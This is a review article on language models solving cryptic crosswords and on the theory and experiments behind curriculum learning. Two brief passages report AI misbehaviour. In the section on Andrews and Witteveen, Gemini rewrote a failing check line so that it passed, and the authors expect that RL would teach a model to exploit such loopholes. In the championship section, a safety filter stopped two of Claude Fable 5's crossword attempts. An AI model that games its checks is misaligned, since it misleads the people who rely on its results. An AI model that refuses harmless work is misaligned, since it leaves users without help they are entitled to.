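In *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?*, Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the Guardian clues alone. Mistral-7B, an open model with roughly thirty times as many weights as T5-base, solved 13.0 percent of the test clues on the random split and 1.2 percent on the word-initial disjoint split. T5-base with its curriculum solved 21.8 and 6.5 percent. LLaMA2-7B, Meta's open model of similar size, did worse than Mistral on both splits. Sadallah and colleagues proposed trying curricula and step-by-step reasoning prompts next.

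### Why Mistral fell behind T5

The curriculum can't fully explain why T5-base beat Mistral on the random split, because T5-base also beat it without a curriculum, scoring 16.3 percent. Mistral is far larger, so something in its training or scoring probably lowered its result.

Sadallah and colleagues had limited hardware and used QLoRA, which stores the model's original weights at reduced precision (quantization), leaves them fixed, and trains only a small set of added weights. Rozner and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

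The scoring also differed. Rozner and colleagues scored the best of 100 candidates after the length filter. Sadallah and colleagues took one output and cut it to the number of words and letters given in the clue. For "Unaware of how developers work (2,3,4)", this turned "in the dark about it all" into the correct answer, "in the dark". Cutting can correct an answer that is too long, but it doesn't give the model another attempt when the first word is wrong.

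On the random split, 74 to 82 percent of the fine-tuned model's uncut outputs had the wrong length, depending on the prompt. After 85,428 examples of short answers, a model would normally have learned when to stop. The errors may be due to a fault in the set-up, such as training text without a marker for the end of the answer, though Sadallah and colleagues don't discuss this.

Mistral did somewhat better on the Times and Telegraph clues of *Cryptonite* (2021). Fine-tuned on that larger training set, it scored 14.0 or 15.7 percent, depending on the prompt. On the comparable disjoint split, T5-large scored 10.9 percent without a curriculum and 19.9 percent with one. The larger model therefore beat T5 without a curriculum on *Cryptonite* but lost to it on the other dataset. Sadallah and colleagues did not compare Mistral with and without the subtasks, so their results can't show what a curriculum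 would add.

The extra data splits suggest where training on American clues might help. One keeps a single clue for each answer in the random split, which should leave few test answers in the training set, and Mistral scored about 8 percent on it. When the word-initial disjoint split was reduced the same way, Mistral scored 1.5 to 1.7 percent. The two training sets are similar in size, with 47,844 and 42,793 clues, so the gap fits the explanation that fine-tuning makes a model avoid words with unfamiliar openings. If so, training on American clues would probably raise Mistral's score on the word-initial disjoint split even if the model learned nothing about wordplay.

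### Larger models without fine-tuning

In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha and colleagues did no training and instead put five solved clues in the prompt as examples. On 2,000 clues sampled from the word-initial disjoint split, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.7 percent, Claude 3 Sonnet 10.8 percent and Llama 3 70B 6.4 percent. GPT-4 Turbo reached 20.85 percent when it reasoned step by step and gave the most common of three answers.

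Training data drawn from much of the web may include old Guardian puzzles with their solutions. To test for memorisation, Saha and colleagues collected Guardian clues published after May 20, 2024, later than the training data of every model they tested. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.5 percent of these, so memorised solutions probably explain little of its score.

A manual check of GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning covered 100 recent clues from Lovatts, a puzzle publisher whose clues were much easier for the models. GPT-4 Turbo got 65 right, and its reasoning for 48 of those had no factual or logical error. For the other 17, it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, as a human solver might by guessing from the definition.

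The large models were better at spelling than the small ones. Saha and colleagues asked models to count the letters in words common enough to be single tokens, and then in random strings of the same lengths. Mistral 7B counted correctly for 47.9 percent of the words and 28.2 percent of the strings, while GPT-4 Turbo did so for 99.8 and 98.8 percent. At least for counting, GPT-4 Turbo already had much of the skill with letters that the subtasks trained in T5, but Mistral did not. GPT-4 Turbo still gave an answer of the wrong length to 26.2 percent of the cryptic clues.

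### Which steps of a clue the models failed

In *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?*, Sadallah and colleagues returned to the puzzles and tested parts of the solving process separately on LLaMA3, Google's Gemma2 and ChatGPT. The clues came from a blog that explains the Times crossword.

| Task | Clues | LLaMA3 | Gemma2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the clue | 1,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
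| Solve it, given the definition | 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| Pick out the definition | 1,000 | 19.3 | 21.8 | 41.2 |
| Name the type of wordplay | 200 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| Name it, given explanations, examples and the answer | 200 | 23.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers. The 200 clues cover five types of wordplay equally, so a model that always names the same type scores 20 percent. LLaMA3 did this on the basic version of the task, calling every clue a hidden word.

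ChatGPT found the definition in fewer than half the clues, but marking the definition in the prompt raised its score by only 2.8 points. Even if training had taught it to spot every definition, it would still have failed on most of the clues, because it would have had to find a word that fits both the definition and the wordplay. Similarly, practice at unscrambling raised T5's overall accuracy only when the exercises also included a definition.

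The models' explanations were often nonsense. ChatGPT derived "parmesan" by rearranging the letters of "pan" and adding "to cook cheese". Sadallah and colleagues concluded that models "cannot break down the composite task by themselves", and again proposed trying curriculum learning with large language models.

### One model to propose answers, another to explain them

Andrews and Witteveen (2025), in *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving*, did train models on separate parts of the task. They had started in *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* (2024) by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 5,371 examples to explain a clue when given a candidate answer. The 2025 system has three stages:

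1. One copy of Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned on about 470,000 Cryptonite clues, proposes 20 answers to each clue.
2. A second copy, fine-tuned on about 16,800 clues with explanations by crossword bloggers, writes ten possible explanations for each different answer.
3. Gemini 1.5 Flash turns each explanation into a short Python program, and a checker tests it line by line.

For the clue "Cut up over politician on the French case (7)", the program asserts that "cut" can mean AXE, "up" signals a reversal, a politician can be an MP and LE is French for "the". It then joins EXA, MP and LE into EXAMPLE and asserts that this is a synonym for "case". If a line fails, the checker returns a hint, and Gemini may rewrite the program up to twice. If no answer passes, the system uses the most frequent of the 20 proposals.

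On the Cryptonite test set, the first proposal was correct for 15.9 percent of clues and the most frequent proposal for 25.5 percent. The full system solved 32.5 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt. However, Andrews and Witteveen tested the full system on only 200 clues, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and the others on 1,000. They estimate a 92 percent probability that their system is better than GPT-4o. On the validation clues, GPT-4o scored higher, with 29.8 percent compared with 28.0 percent for the system.

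The checker may have contributed less than the design suggests. Siddhartha Chatterjee, who later built his own crossword solver, audited the released code in *DARMOK* (2026). On the 200 validation clues, choosing the answer the checker approved most often, with no fallback, solved 14.0 percent, while choosing the most frequently proposed answer solved 28.0 percent, the same as the full system.

This division of labour resembles a subtask curriculum, but the skills stay in separate models. The model that proposes answers never trains on explanations, so the experiment can't show whether learning one skill makes the other easier to learn. It is still a useful comparison for T5, because the proposing model, Gemma2-9B, was trained only on the hard task. T5-large with its curriculum scored 19.9 percent on Cryptonite, while Gemma2-9B scored 15.9 or 25.5 percent, depending on how its answer was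 chosen. The higher figure is probably the fairer match, since it and T5's beam search both look for the answer the model considers most likely, while the lower figure comes from a single random sample. On that comparison, Gemma2-9B, which is about twelve times as large, did better without the subtasks than T5-large did with them.

### Which scores are comparable

| System | Guardian, random | Guardian, word-initial disjoint | Cryptonite |
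|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with curriculum | 21.8 | 6.5 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 13.0 | 1.2 | 14.0–15.7 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 8.9 | 9.5 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | – | 18.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | – | – | 27.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned, most frequent of 20 answers | – | – | 25.5 |
| Proposals, explanations and code check | – | – | 32.5 |

T5 here means T5-base for the Guardian clues and T5-large for Cryptonite. All figures are percentages of clues solved without crossing letters.

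Scores in different columns aren't comparable, and scores in the same column are only roughly comparable, because the samples and the treatment of wrong-length answers differ. The safest comparison is between GPT-4o and the Gemma2-9B vote, which Andrews and Witteveen tested on 1,000 clues each from the same set.

The word-initial disjoint column is the easiest to misread, because the split puts only T5 and Mistral, which trained on Guardian clues, at a disadvantage. ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo did no such training, and ChatGPT scored about the same on both splits. GPT-4 Turbo's 18.7 percent is almost three times T5's 6.5 percent, but much of that difference reflects T5's disadvantage. On the random split, where T5 had no such disadvantage, it scored 21.8 percent, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo scored on similar Guardian clues. In 2024, a small specialised model with a curriculum was still about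 level with one of the best general models, provided it had trained on many of the answers.

### The 2026 Times Championship

Two years later that was no longer true. Chatterjee entered a system called Darmok in the Times Crossword Championship in London on October 10, 2026, outside the official standings. It answered all 210 clues in the seven puzzles correctly. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds.

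Darmok sends each clue separately to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, then sends any that remain open to GPT-5.6 Sol. It keeps answers that have enough support from the models and the crossing words, and uses their letters to retry the remaining clues. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra works on the whole puzzle.

After the event, Chatterjee gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each championship puzzle, using a single prompt without the rest of the system. All 21 attempts were perfect, with a median time of 4 minutes 32 seconds. The model's training data end in April 2026, so it can't have memorised these puzzles. The other models failed more often, though frequently for reasons unrelated to wordplay. For example, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 19 of its 21 attempts, and a safety filter stopped the other two.

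Seven puzzles are a small sample, but Darmok's daily record is much longer. The final version solved 1,259 of 1,261 clues from 43 consecutive test puzzles in the Times. On ten harder Mephisto puzzles, which use obscure words from the Chambers Dictionary, it solved 350 of 360 clues.

None of these figures belongs in the table above, because a solver with the whole puzzle can use crossing letters. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 18.7 to 52.85 percent when it had half the letters of each answer. Darmok's first pass is a closer match, because the models see one clue at a time and no letters. On 463 Times clues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70.6 percent this way and Claude Fable 5 solved 79.5 percent. Gemini had only 90 seconds per clue and ran out of time on a quarter of them, but 98.5 percent of the answers it gave were right. GPT-4o scored 27.6 percent on a different set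 of clues, but the difference in clues could hardly account for so large a rise.

### Prompts that spell out the steps

Darmok's standard prompt contains advice on solving and instructions to name the definition and the type of wordplay, explain the wordplay, draft an answer and then give a final one. Chatterjee tested whether these instructions help by removing or rearranging parts of the prompt, using all 463 clues and two models. The test took 6,482 calls, including a repeat of the standard prompt to measure random variation.

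Removing the fields for definition and wordplay type, the draft answer, or the advice made no detectable difference to accuracy after Chatterjee corrected for formatting errors in Claude's output. When the explanation was removed as well, Gemini ran out of time less often, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 98.5 to 90.1 percent. Having to justify an answer apparently made the model less likely to guess.

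Both models reason at length before they write anything in the requested format, and Chatterjee suggests that they do most of the solving during that reasoning. They seem to break clues into steps without help, which Sadallah and colleagues found earlier models could not do. The experiment is only indirect evidence about curricula, because a prompt can remind a model to use a skill it already has, while a subtask curriculum is supposed to teach it a new one.

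### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a large language model on cryptic clues with a subtask curriculum, through either SFT or RL, so the 2024 proposal is still untested.

Two papers come close to testing a curriculum for large language models on crosswords. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on several kinds of problems, including crosswords, to study how models reason. *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR* (2025) did use a curriculum with RL on a word game. The game's rules created conflicting rewards, and training on a harder rule first reduced the conflict and improved the model's play. This curriculum covers the rules of a single game and runs from hard to easy.

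Andrews and Witteveen mention reinforcement learning as a next step for cryptic clues but warn that their checker has loopholes. When a line of the program failed, Gemini sometimes just rewrote it to state that the claim was false, and the new line passed. They expect that a model rewarded for passing the checker would learn to exploit such loopholes. Rewarding only the correct answer would avoid this, but a model would then get no reward on clues it can't yet solve.

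The success of general models doesn't settle the question either. It shows that a model can solve cryptic crosswords without its users first training it on crossword subtasks, but the model may already have practised them. Developers don't publish most of their training data or the order in which they use it. The web has dictionaries, lists of American crossword clues and blogs that explain each day's cryptic puzzle. Training on those pages would give a model something like T5's subtasks and much more, probably mixed in with its other data. Some developers also order later training by difficulty in RL, but outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was trained in either of these ways.

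The improvement since 2024 cannot be credited to any one cause, because the newer models differ from GPT-4 Turbo in their training data and methods and also spend far longer reasoning about each clue. T5 and the fine-tuned Mistral had to answer straight away.

A curriculum could hardly improve the score of a model that already solves every championship puzzle, so a useful test would need a smaller model. Gemma2-9B has plenty of room to improve, since it got about a quarter of the Cryptonite clues right after hard-only training. The bloggers' explanations could supply subtasks for one kind of curriculum. For a difficulty curriculum, the easy stage could use the clues that Cryptonite marks as coming from the Times Quick Cryptic, a puzzle for beginners. These clues are easier for models too, as GPT-4o solved 47.4 percent of them and 26.0 percent of the rest. Cost is not much of a barrier, since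 Andrews and Witteveen spent less than 50 dollars on training their Gemma2 models.

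## Why might an easier task help a transformer learn a harder one?

Gradient descent trains a network by making small changes to its weights that slightly reduce the error on the current examples. This works if a network that has learned one part of a task does a little better than one that has learned nothing. On some composed tasks, though, learning one part doesn't reduce the error until the network has learned all the others too. Hard examples then provide almost no signal about any single part, while easier examples can provide a signal about one part at a time.

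Theorists have proved versions of this claim for artificial tasks. Their proofs show that including easy examples can help a great deal, but they give weaker support for putting those examples first. Many also assume an untrained network, whereas T5 and large language models are pretrained.

### Parity and the missing signal

The standard example is parity. The input is a row of d bits, and the network has to learn which k of them are relevant. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

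Suppose there are eight bits, the first three are relevant, and a network has found only the first two. Say these are 1 and 0. If the third bit is 0, the answer is 1, and if the third bit is 1, the answer is 0. Both are equally likely, so the network scores 50 percent, no better than guessing. The same is true for any other values of the first two bits, and for any selection that leaves out a relevant bit.

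Only the full combination of five bits predicts the answer, so giving slightly more weight to the first bit doesn't change the average error. There are about 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100.

Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits from roughly d examples by treating them as simultaneous equations. The task is hard specifically for learners that look for correlations, as gradient descent does. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps, so each extra relevant bit would multiply the training time by d. Proofs exist only under specific assumptions.

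An easier task removes the obstacle. If the answer depends only on the first bit, gradient descent can find that bit because it predicts the answer perfectly. If the next task is the parity of the first two bits, a network that already uses the first has only one more bit to find, and each later task adds one more.

### When easy inputs are rare

Easier inputs can also help when the task stays the same. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, wrote the bits as +1 and −1, so the answer is the product of the relevant bits. They mixed dense inputs, which have about as many −1s as +1s, with sparse inputs, which are mostly +1s.

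When a sparse input contains a single −1, the answer reveals whether that bit is relevant, because the product is −1 if it is and +1 if it isn't. More generally, if the bits have an average value of μ, the covariance between the answer and a bit is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) if the bit is relevant and zero if it isn't. In dense inputs μ is zero, so the covariance doesn't distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

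The curriculum trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole data set, while the alternative draws from the whole data set in random order throughout. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with the curriculum, a two-layer network can learn any parity of a fixed number of bits in about d steps, where d is the number of input bits. With random order, no fully connected network of similar size can do it in fewer than about d² steps if there are at least six relevant bits and sparse inputs are rarer than about 1 in d⁴, which is 1 in 100 million for 100-bit inputs.

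Both results apply to gradient descent with artificial noise, and the positive one also holds without the noise. The positive result is also limited to training the two layers one after the other, with a loss function that simplifies the proof.

The sparse inputs are so rare that, in random order, they barely affect the average update. When the network trains on them first, they alone determine the early updates. For the same number of steps, the network trains on far more sparse inputs than it would under random sampling, so this curriculum changes the mixture of inputs as well as their order.

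Experiments on a five-bit parity among 100 bits showed the same dependence. Training with the curriculum took the same number of steps whatever the share of sparse inputs, while training in random order took longer as sparse inputs became rarer. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning.

### In stages or all at once

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to multi-step reasoning. For example, someone who reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday must also know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays. The task is a long chain of such steps, alternating between facts in the prompt and facts the model must have learned.

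Formally, there are N items and 2k permutations, which are tables that send each item to a different place in the list. The prompt contains k of these tables, σ₁ to σₖ, and a starting item x. The other k tables, π₁ to πₖ, are hidden and stay the same for every example. The correct output is

(σₖ ∘ πₖ ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x),

which means applying the first hidden table, then the first table in the prompt, and so on. With five items, π₁ might send 3 to 5 and σ₁ might send 5 to 2, after which π₂ takes over from 2. Someone who knows every hidden table except one loses the trail at that point, and each of the five items is then equally likely to be the answer. As with parity, a partial solution is no better than a guess.

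The lower bound for hard-only training uses the statistical query model, in which the learner can't inspect single examples and can only request averages over the data, which come with a small error. Gradient descent is similar because each update is an average over examples. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind, trained only on the full k-step task, needs either N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so either the number of examples or the running time must grow exponentially with k, even though roughly Nk examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables.

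The staged curriculum trains on chains of one step, then two, four, and so on up to k, where a step is one hidden table followed by one from the prompt. At each stage, a new layer of the transformer learns to join two shorter chains that the layer below can already compute, so log₂k + 1 layers are enough. Each stage needs about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies this number by 16, but it squares the exponential bound for training only on the hard task.

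A further theorem extends the guarantee, with the same k⁴N⁶ condition, to mixed training, where the network trains on all the chain lengths at once. A layer that has learned nothing spreads its attention evenly over the input and passes on no useful signal, so the layers above it can't learn yet. The first layer learns from the one-step chains, which allows the second to learn from the two-step chains, and so on. The network therefore learns the lengths from easy to hard even though the data arrive together.

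For this task, then, the training data has to include the easy examples, but they don't have to come first. Staged training could still be somewhat faster, since the theorems only give upper limits on what each method needs.

The result is compatible with Abbe and colleagues' lower bound, which applies when easy inputs are extremely rare, because Wang and colleagues give every chain length equal weight. Order should matter most when a shuffled data set would contain too few easy examples to have much influence. T5's crossword curriculum had plenty of subtask examples, which is another reason to suspect that shuffling them in with the clues would have worked about as well.

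Wang and colleagues' guarantees apply to a simplified transformer with only attention layers. The researchers fix part of each layer in advance to suit a known solution, and train each layer's attention with essentially one very large gradient step. They also tested a more standard transformer on four-step chains. It learned the task from 100,000 examples split evenly among one-, two- and four-step chains, but failed when all the examples had four steps.

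### Writing out the steps

A teacher can also reveal the parts of a hard task by labelling the intermediate results. Each training example is then a full instance of the target task, and no easier examples are needed.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, applied this to a parity in which half of the d bits are relevant. With eight bits, four of them relevant, the network learns to write the parity of the first relevant pair, then the parity of the second pair, then the parity of those two results. Each result depends on only two earlier symbols, however long the input is.

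During training, the network is given the correct earlier results, but at test time it has to rely on its own. Wies and colleagues showed that the error rate on the final answer is still at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps. They also proved that a simple recurrent network trained with the intermediate labels can learn the task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d. Without those labels, standard gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

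The positive result extends to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function can be computed by a circuit of simple logic gates, with each gate's output serving as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. The proof assumes a very wide network in which only the recurrent weights are trained, but an experiment with a transformer the size of BERT-base gave consistent results. The transformer easily learned a 32-bit version with intermediate labels, and learned nothing without them in more than two million steps.

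Worked solutions play a similar role in supervised fine-tuning of large language models. If they already break a problem into simple steps, an easy-to-hard curriculum has less to add. But someone has to know the steps to write them down, and a cryptic clue and its answer don't show them.

Combining easier inputs with written intermediate steps doesn't necessarily help more than using either alone. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) studies parity with unbalanced inputs, which reveal the positions of the relevant bits. A one-layer transformer can learn this task in a single update without intermediate steps. When training includes the steps, however, the paper's theorem shows that greater imbalance always makes the result worse.

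A curriculum can also start with written steps and gradually remove them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with every step written out, then keep solving it as the steps are removed one by one, until it gives the answer directly. Learning to do this from final answers alone is computationally hard. In separate experiments on tracking a changing state, a single mixture of short and long worked solutions could also work without a gradual schedule. But as the model learned to skip more steps, its accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution.

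### Proofs about post-training

RL usually rewards only the final answer, so the problem of the missing signal returns. Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 cover this case for a model that already has some ability.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, compare the total number of examples needed across all stages of a curriculum with the number needed to train directly on the target task. Suppose that each of L stages needs C examples, while direct training needs C^L. With five stages and ten examples per stage, the curriculum needs 50 examples and direct training needs 100,000. A curriculum saves little if the model already solves the target task fairly often, because direct training then needs few examples.

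Their main theorem applies this to reasoning as a path through a tree. At each step, the model chooses one of about d items and combines it with the result so far. It can already perform every operation, such as adding two numbers or taking the parity of two bits, but it chooses the items at random, so the chance that the whole path is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. The reward is also misleading, because a path with a wrong bit still gives the right answer half the time in the parity task.

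One curriculum stops the model after one step, then two, and so on, and checks the result each time. The other gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and gradually shortens the part it provides. Bu and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the length of the path under both curricula, but exponentially under direct training. The comparison favours the curricula, though, because they give the model feedback on intermediate results, which direct training does not, and update it once per stage, while direct training updates it only once in total.

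Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, found a missing signal in a different task. The prompt lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order and gives a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward if that is the chain it started on. At first, the model moves forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps to the other chain.

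If the starting point is far from the end, the model will almost certainly jump on the way. It then has a nearly equal chance of reaching either end, so the reward provides almost no information about whether its first step was right. If the end is only one link away, a forward step earns the reward immediately.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a fixed share of such easy examples is enough for the model to learn to move forward reliably and then handle starting points at any distance. The training time grows with the square of the chain's length. If every training example starts far from the end, the model barely changes unless it trains for a time exponential in that length. The easy and hard examples are mixed throughout training, so here again the easy ones help without having to come first.

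The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and assumes exact average gradients. The positive result also excludes examples of medium difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this exclusion is a limitation of the proof, and in their experiments, learning succeeded when such examples were included.

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner creates its own easier problems by cutting long calculations into shorter ones. In the SFT version, the learner can request the correct state at any point in a calculation of T steps, and it needs far fewer of these labels than the roughly T required by methods without a curriculum. In a related RL result, a model builds on its ability to solve short stretches. Both results rely on each state depending only on the previous state and the next input, so any stretch of the calculation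 is a smaller problem of the same kind. Cryptic clues can't be divided this way, because finding a synonym and rearranging letters are different operations.

A curriculum can be effective without running from easy to hard. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that SFT needs exponentially fewer worked solutions when the learner requests them for the problems it currently struggles with. The proof makes no assumption about how difficult the problems are.

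### What a pretrained model can already do

The proofs make very different assumptions about the model's initial abilities.

| Proof | Ability at the start | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | None | Which bits are relevant |
| Wang and colleagues | None, but part of each layer suits the solution | The hidden tables and how to chain them |
| Wies and colleagues | None | How to compute each labelled step |
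| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Moves forward slightly more often than backward | How to move forward reliably |
| Bu and colleagues | Performs every operation correctly | Which item to use at each step |

A large language model is usually closer to the cases in the last two rows. It may already know how to add numbers or find synonyms, in which case easier tasks that teach those skills add little. Bu and colleagues show that easier tasks can still be useful. A model that performs every operation perfectly may almost never choose the right sequence of operations, but it can succeed often enough on shorter problems to learn from the reward.

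Two tests on pretrained models suggest that the benefit can be large or small. Ran-Milo and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems at difficulty level 15, it solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6 percent. Easy problems also helped substantially in a further test that kept the training budget, the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed. Training only on hard problems was therefore much less effective here, but it still had some success, whereas in the theorem it is hopeless.

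Bu and colleagues found a much smaller effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B on number puzzles, competition mathematics and planning. They gave the model between 1 and 256 attempts at each problem and averaged the share of problems it solved at least once. The average was 26.9 percent after GRPO without a curriculum, 29.0 percent with a curriculum that gradually lengthened the reasoning, and 28.5 percent with one that gradually shortened the hints. On mathematics, the hint curriculum did worse than GRPO without a curriculum. But in their small parity simulation, the curricula needed 76 examples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million.

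Training only on the hard task is also less hopeless for cryptic clues than for parity, because a solver who understands only the definition has far better odds than someone guessing from the whole dictionary. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore teach T5 something about definitions even when it can't follow the wordplay. The wordplay is closer to the tasks in the curriculum theorems, since recognising an anagram signal is of little use to a model that can't rearrange the letters. But none of those theorems covers the method used on T5, which was to train it on different operations separately and leave it to combine them.

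## Does the order matter when a large language model sees the same data?

The proofs give only weak support for putting easy examples first rather than just including them. Researchers have tested this directly by keeping the problems and the training budget fixed and changing only the order. In most of these experiments, large language models do about as well when trained on shuffled problems as on sorted ones. In a few, order had a large effect, and in some of those, starting with the hard problems worked better.

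An earlier result from image recognition pointed the same way. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They tried 180 ways of enlarging the training set over time, testing each with easy images first, hard images first, and a random order. None improved significantly on ordinary training, which uses all the images from the start. The random order, which served as a control because the training set still grew but without progressing from easy to hard, did as well as the curriculum.

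Putting easy images first did help when Wu and colleagues cut training from 35,200 updates to 1,760 or 352, and when they gave some images wrong labels. A curriculum may therefore speed up learning even where it doesn't improve the final result. They also found that networks learn images in much the same order from one run to the next, even when the images are shown in random order. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' theorem on mixed chain lengths, the network learns short chains before long ones although nobody sorted them.

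### Five schedules for arithmetic and logic

Mordig and colleagues tested six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 9 billion weights, on three kinds of synthetic problem. In a chain problem, each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, receives 14 more, and then has 5 metres more than Alex, so Alex has 24. A sum problem lists what several people own and asks for the total. The third kind is the knights-and-knaves puzzle.

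The models trained on lower difficulty levels, and the main tests used higher ones.

| Problem | Levels in training | Levels in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1–5 steps | 6–18 steps |
| Sum | 2–10 numbers | 11–19 numbers |
| Knights and knaves | 3–6 characters | 7–10 characters |

Mordig and colleagues compared five schedules:

- random sampling from all the training levels throughout;
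- one level at a time, from easy to hard;
- one level at a time, from hard to easy;
- the easiest level first, with harder levels joining it;
- the hardest level first, with easier levels joining it.

Every schedule had the same number of updates. The experiments covered SFT on worked solutions, GRPO, and PPO, an older RL method. The table shows some of the GRPO results on the hardest tests, as percentages of correct answers.

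| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Random sampling | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chains, 11–18 steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chains, 11–18 steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Chains, 11–18 steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Chains, 11–18 steps | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sums, 16–19 numbers | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sums, 16–19 numbers | 10 | 87 | 85 |
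| Qwen3 0.6B | Sums, 16–19 numbers | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training raised the larger Llama model's score on long sums by more than 70 points, while the choice between these two schedules changed it by two. Each level has 128 test problems, so each chain score comes from 1,024 problems and each sum score from 512. Differences of one or two points are within the sampling error. Single levels show bigger gaps. For example, on sums of 12 numbers, Qwen3 0.6B scored 82 percent with the curriculum and 74 percent with random sampling. But a gap of that size could be due to chance with 128 problems, and other levels favour random sampling.

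The other three schedules did no better, and neither did any schedule under SFT. The training method mattered more than the schedule. GRPO generally improved accuracy on the harder problems if the model had some initial ability, whereas SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on sums and logic puzzles below its starting level. Answer length also hardly varied with the schedule. Mordig and colleagues suggest this may explain the equal scores, since the order of the problems doesn't seem to have changed how much the models reasoned.

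The schedules didn't use quite the same mixture of levels. Each one repeated its last phase, so in the easy-to-hard chain runs a third of the training went to five-step problems, compared with a fifth under random sampling. A benefit from the order could in principle have cancelled out some harm from the changed mixture, although that would be odd across so many models and problems. The GRPO runs on the logic puzzles were also short, at 40 batches of 256 puzzles, so the schedules had little time to produce different results.

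Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic problems, medium-sized models and schedules fixed in advance, and that they didn't examine whether a curriculum speeds up learning. They also didn't train any models on hard problems alone, so their result doesn't show that easy problems are useless. Random sampling included plenty of easy problems, and the models could already solve many of them. The smaller Llama model got 95 percent of the one-step chains right before any fine-tuning.

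Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, had already tried a curriculum on knights and knaves puzzles with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They trained it by RL on puzzles with three characters, then four, and so on up to seven, making one pass over each level. The comparison run also covered each puzzle once, but with all the levels mixed together. The curriculum scored slightly higher in the middle of training, but they concluded that its practical necessity is "not conclusively supported".

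In the introduction to the same paper, Xie and colleagues write that a well-designed curriculum "always outperforms random shuffle". Their experiment can't support that, because it was one comparison on one task and the gap was small and temporary. They used mixed training for their main model, which raised its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters from 19 to 89 percent.

### When later training erases earlier skills

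In one controlled RL study, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the curriculum did worse than mixed training. The study used short stories in which objects change hands, break or get repaired. Some questions ask for an object's final state, and others ask for a missing event. A story is harder if more events affect the object in question, or if it includes more people and irrelevant objects.

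Zhu and colleagues pretrained a small transformer, with 107 million weights, only on easy stories, then trained it with GRPO on a fixed budget of 220,000 tasks. One version drew from all the target levels throughout, a second went through them from easy to hard in three blocks, and a third did so in six. Mixed training did best and the six-block curriculum did worst for both types of question and both kinds of difficulty.

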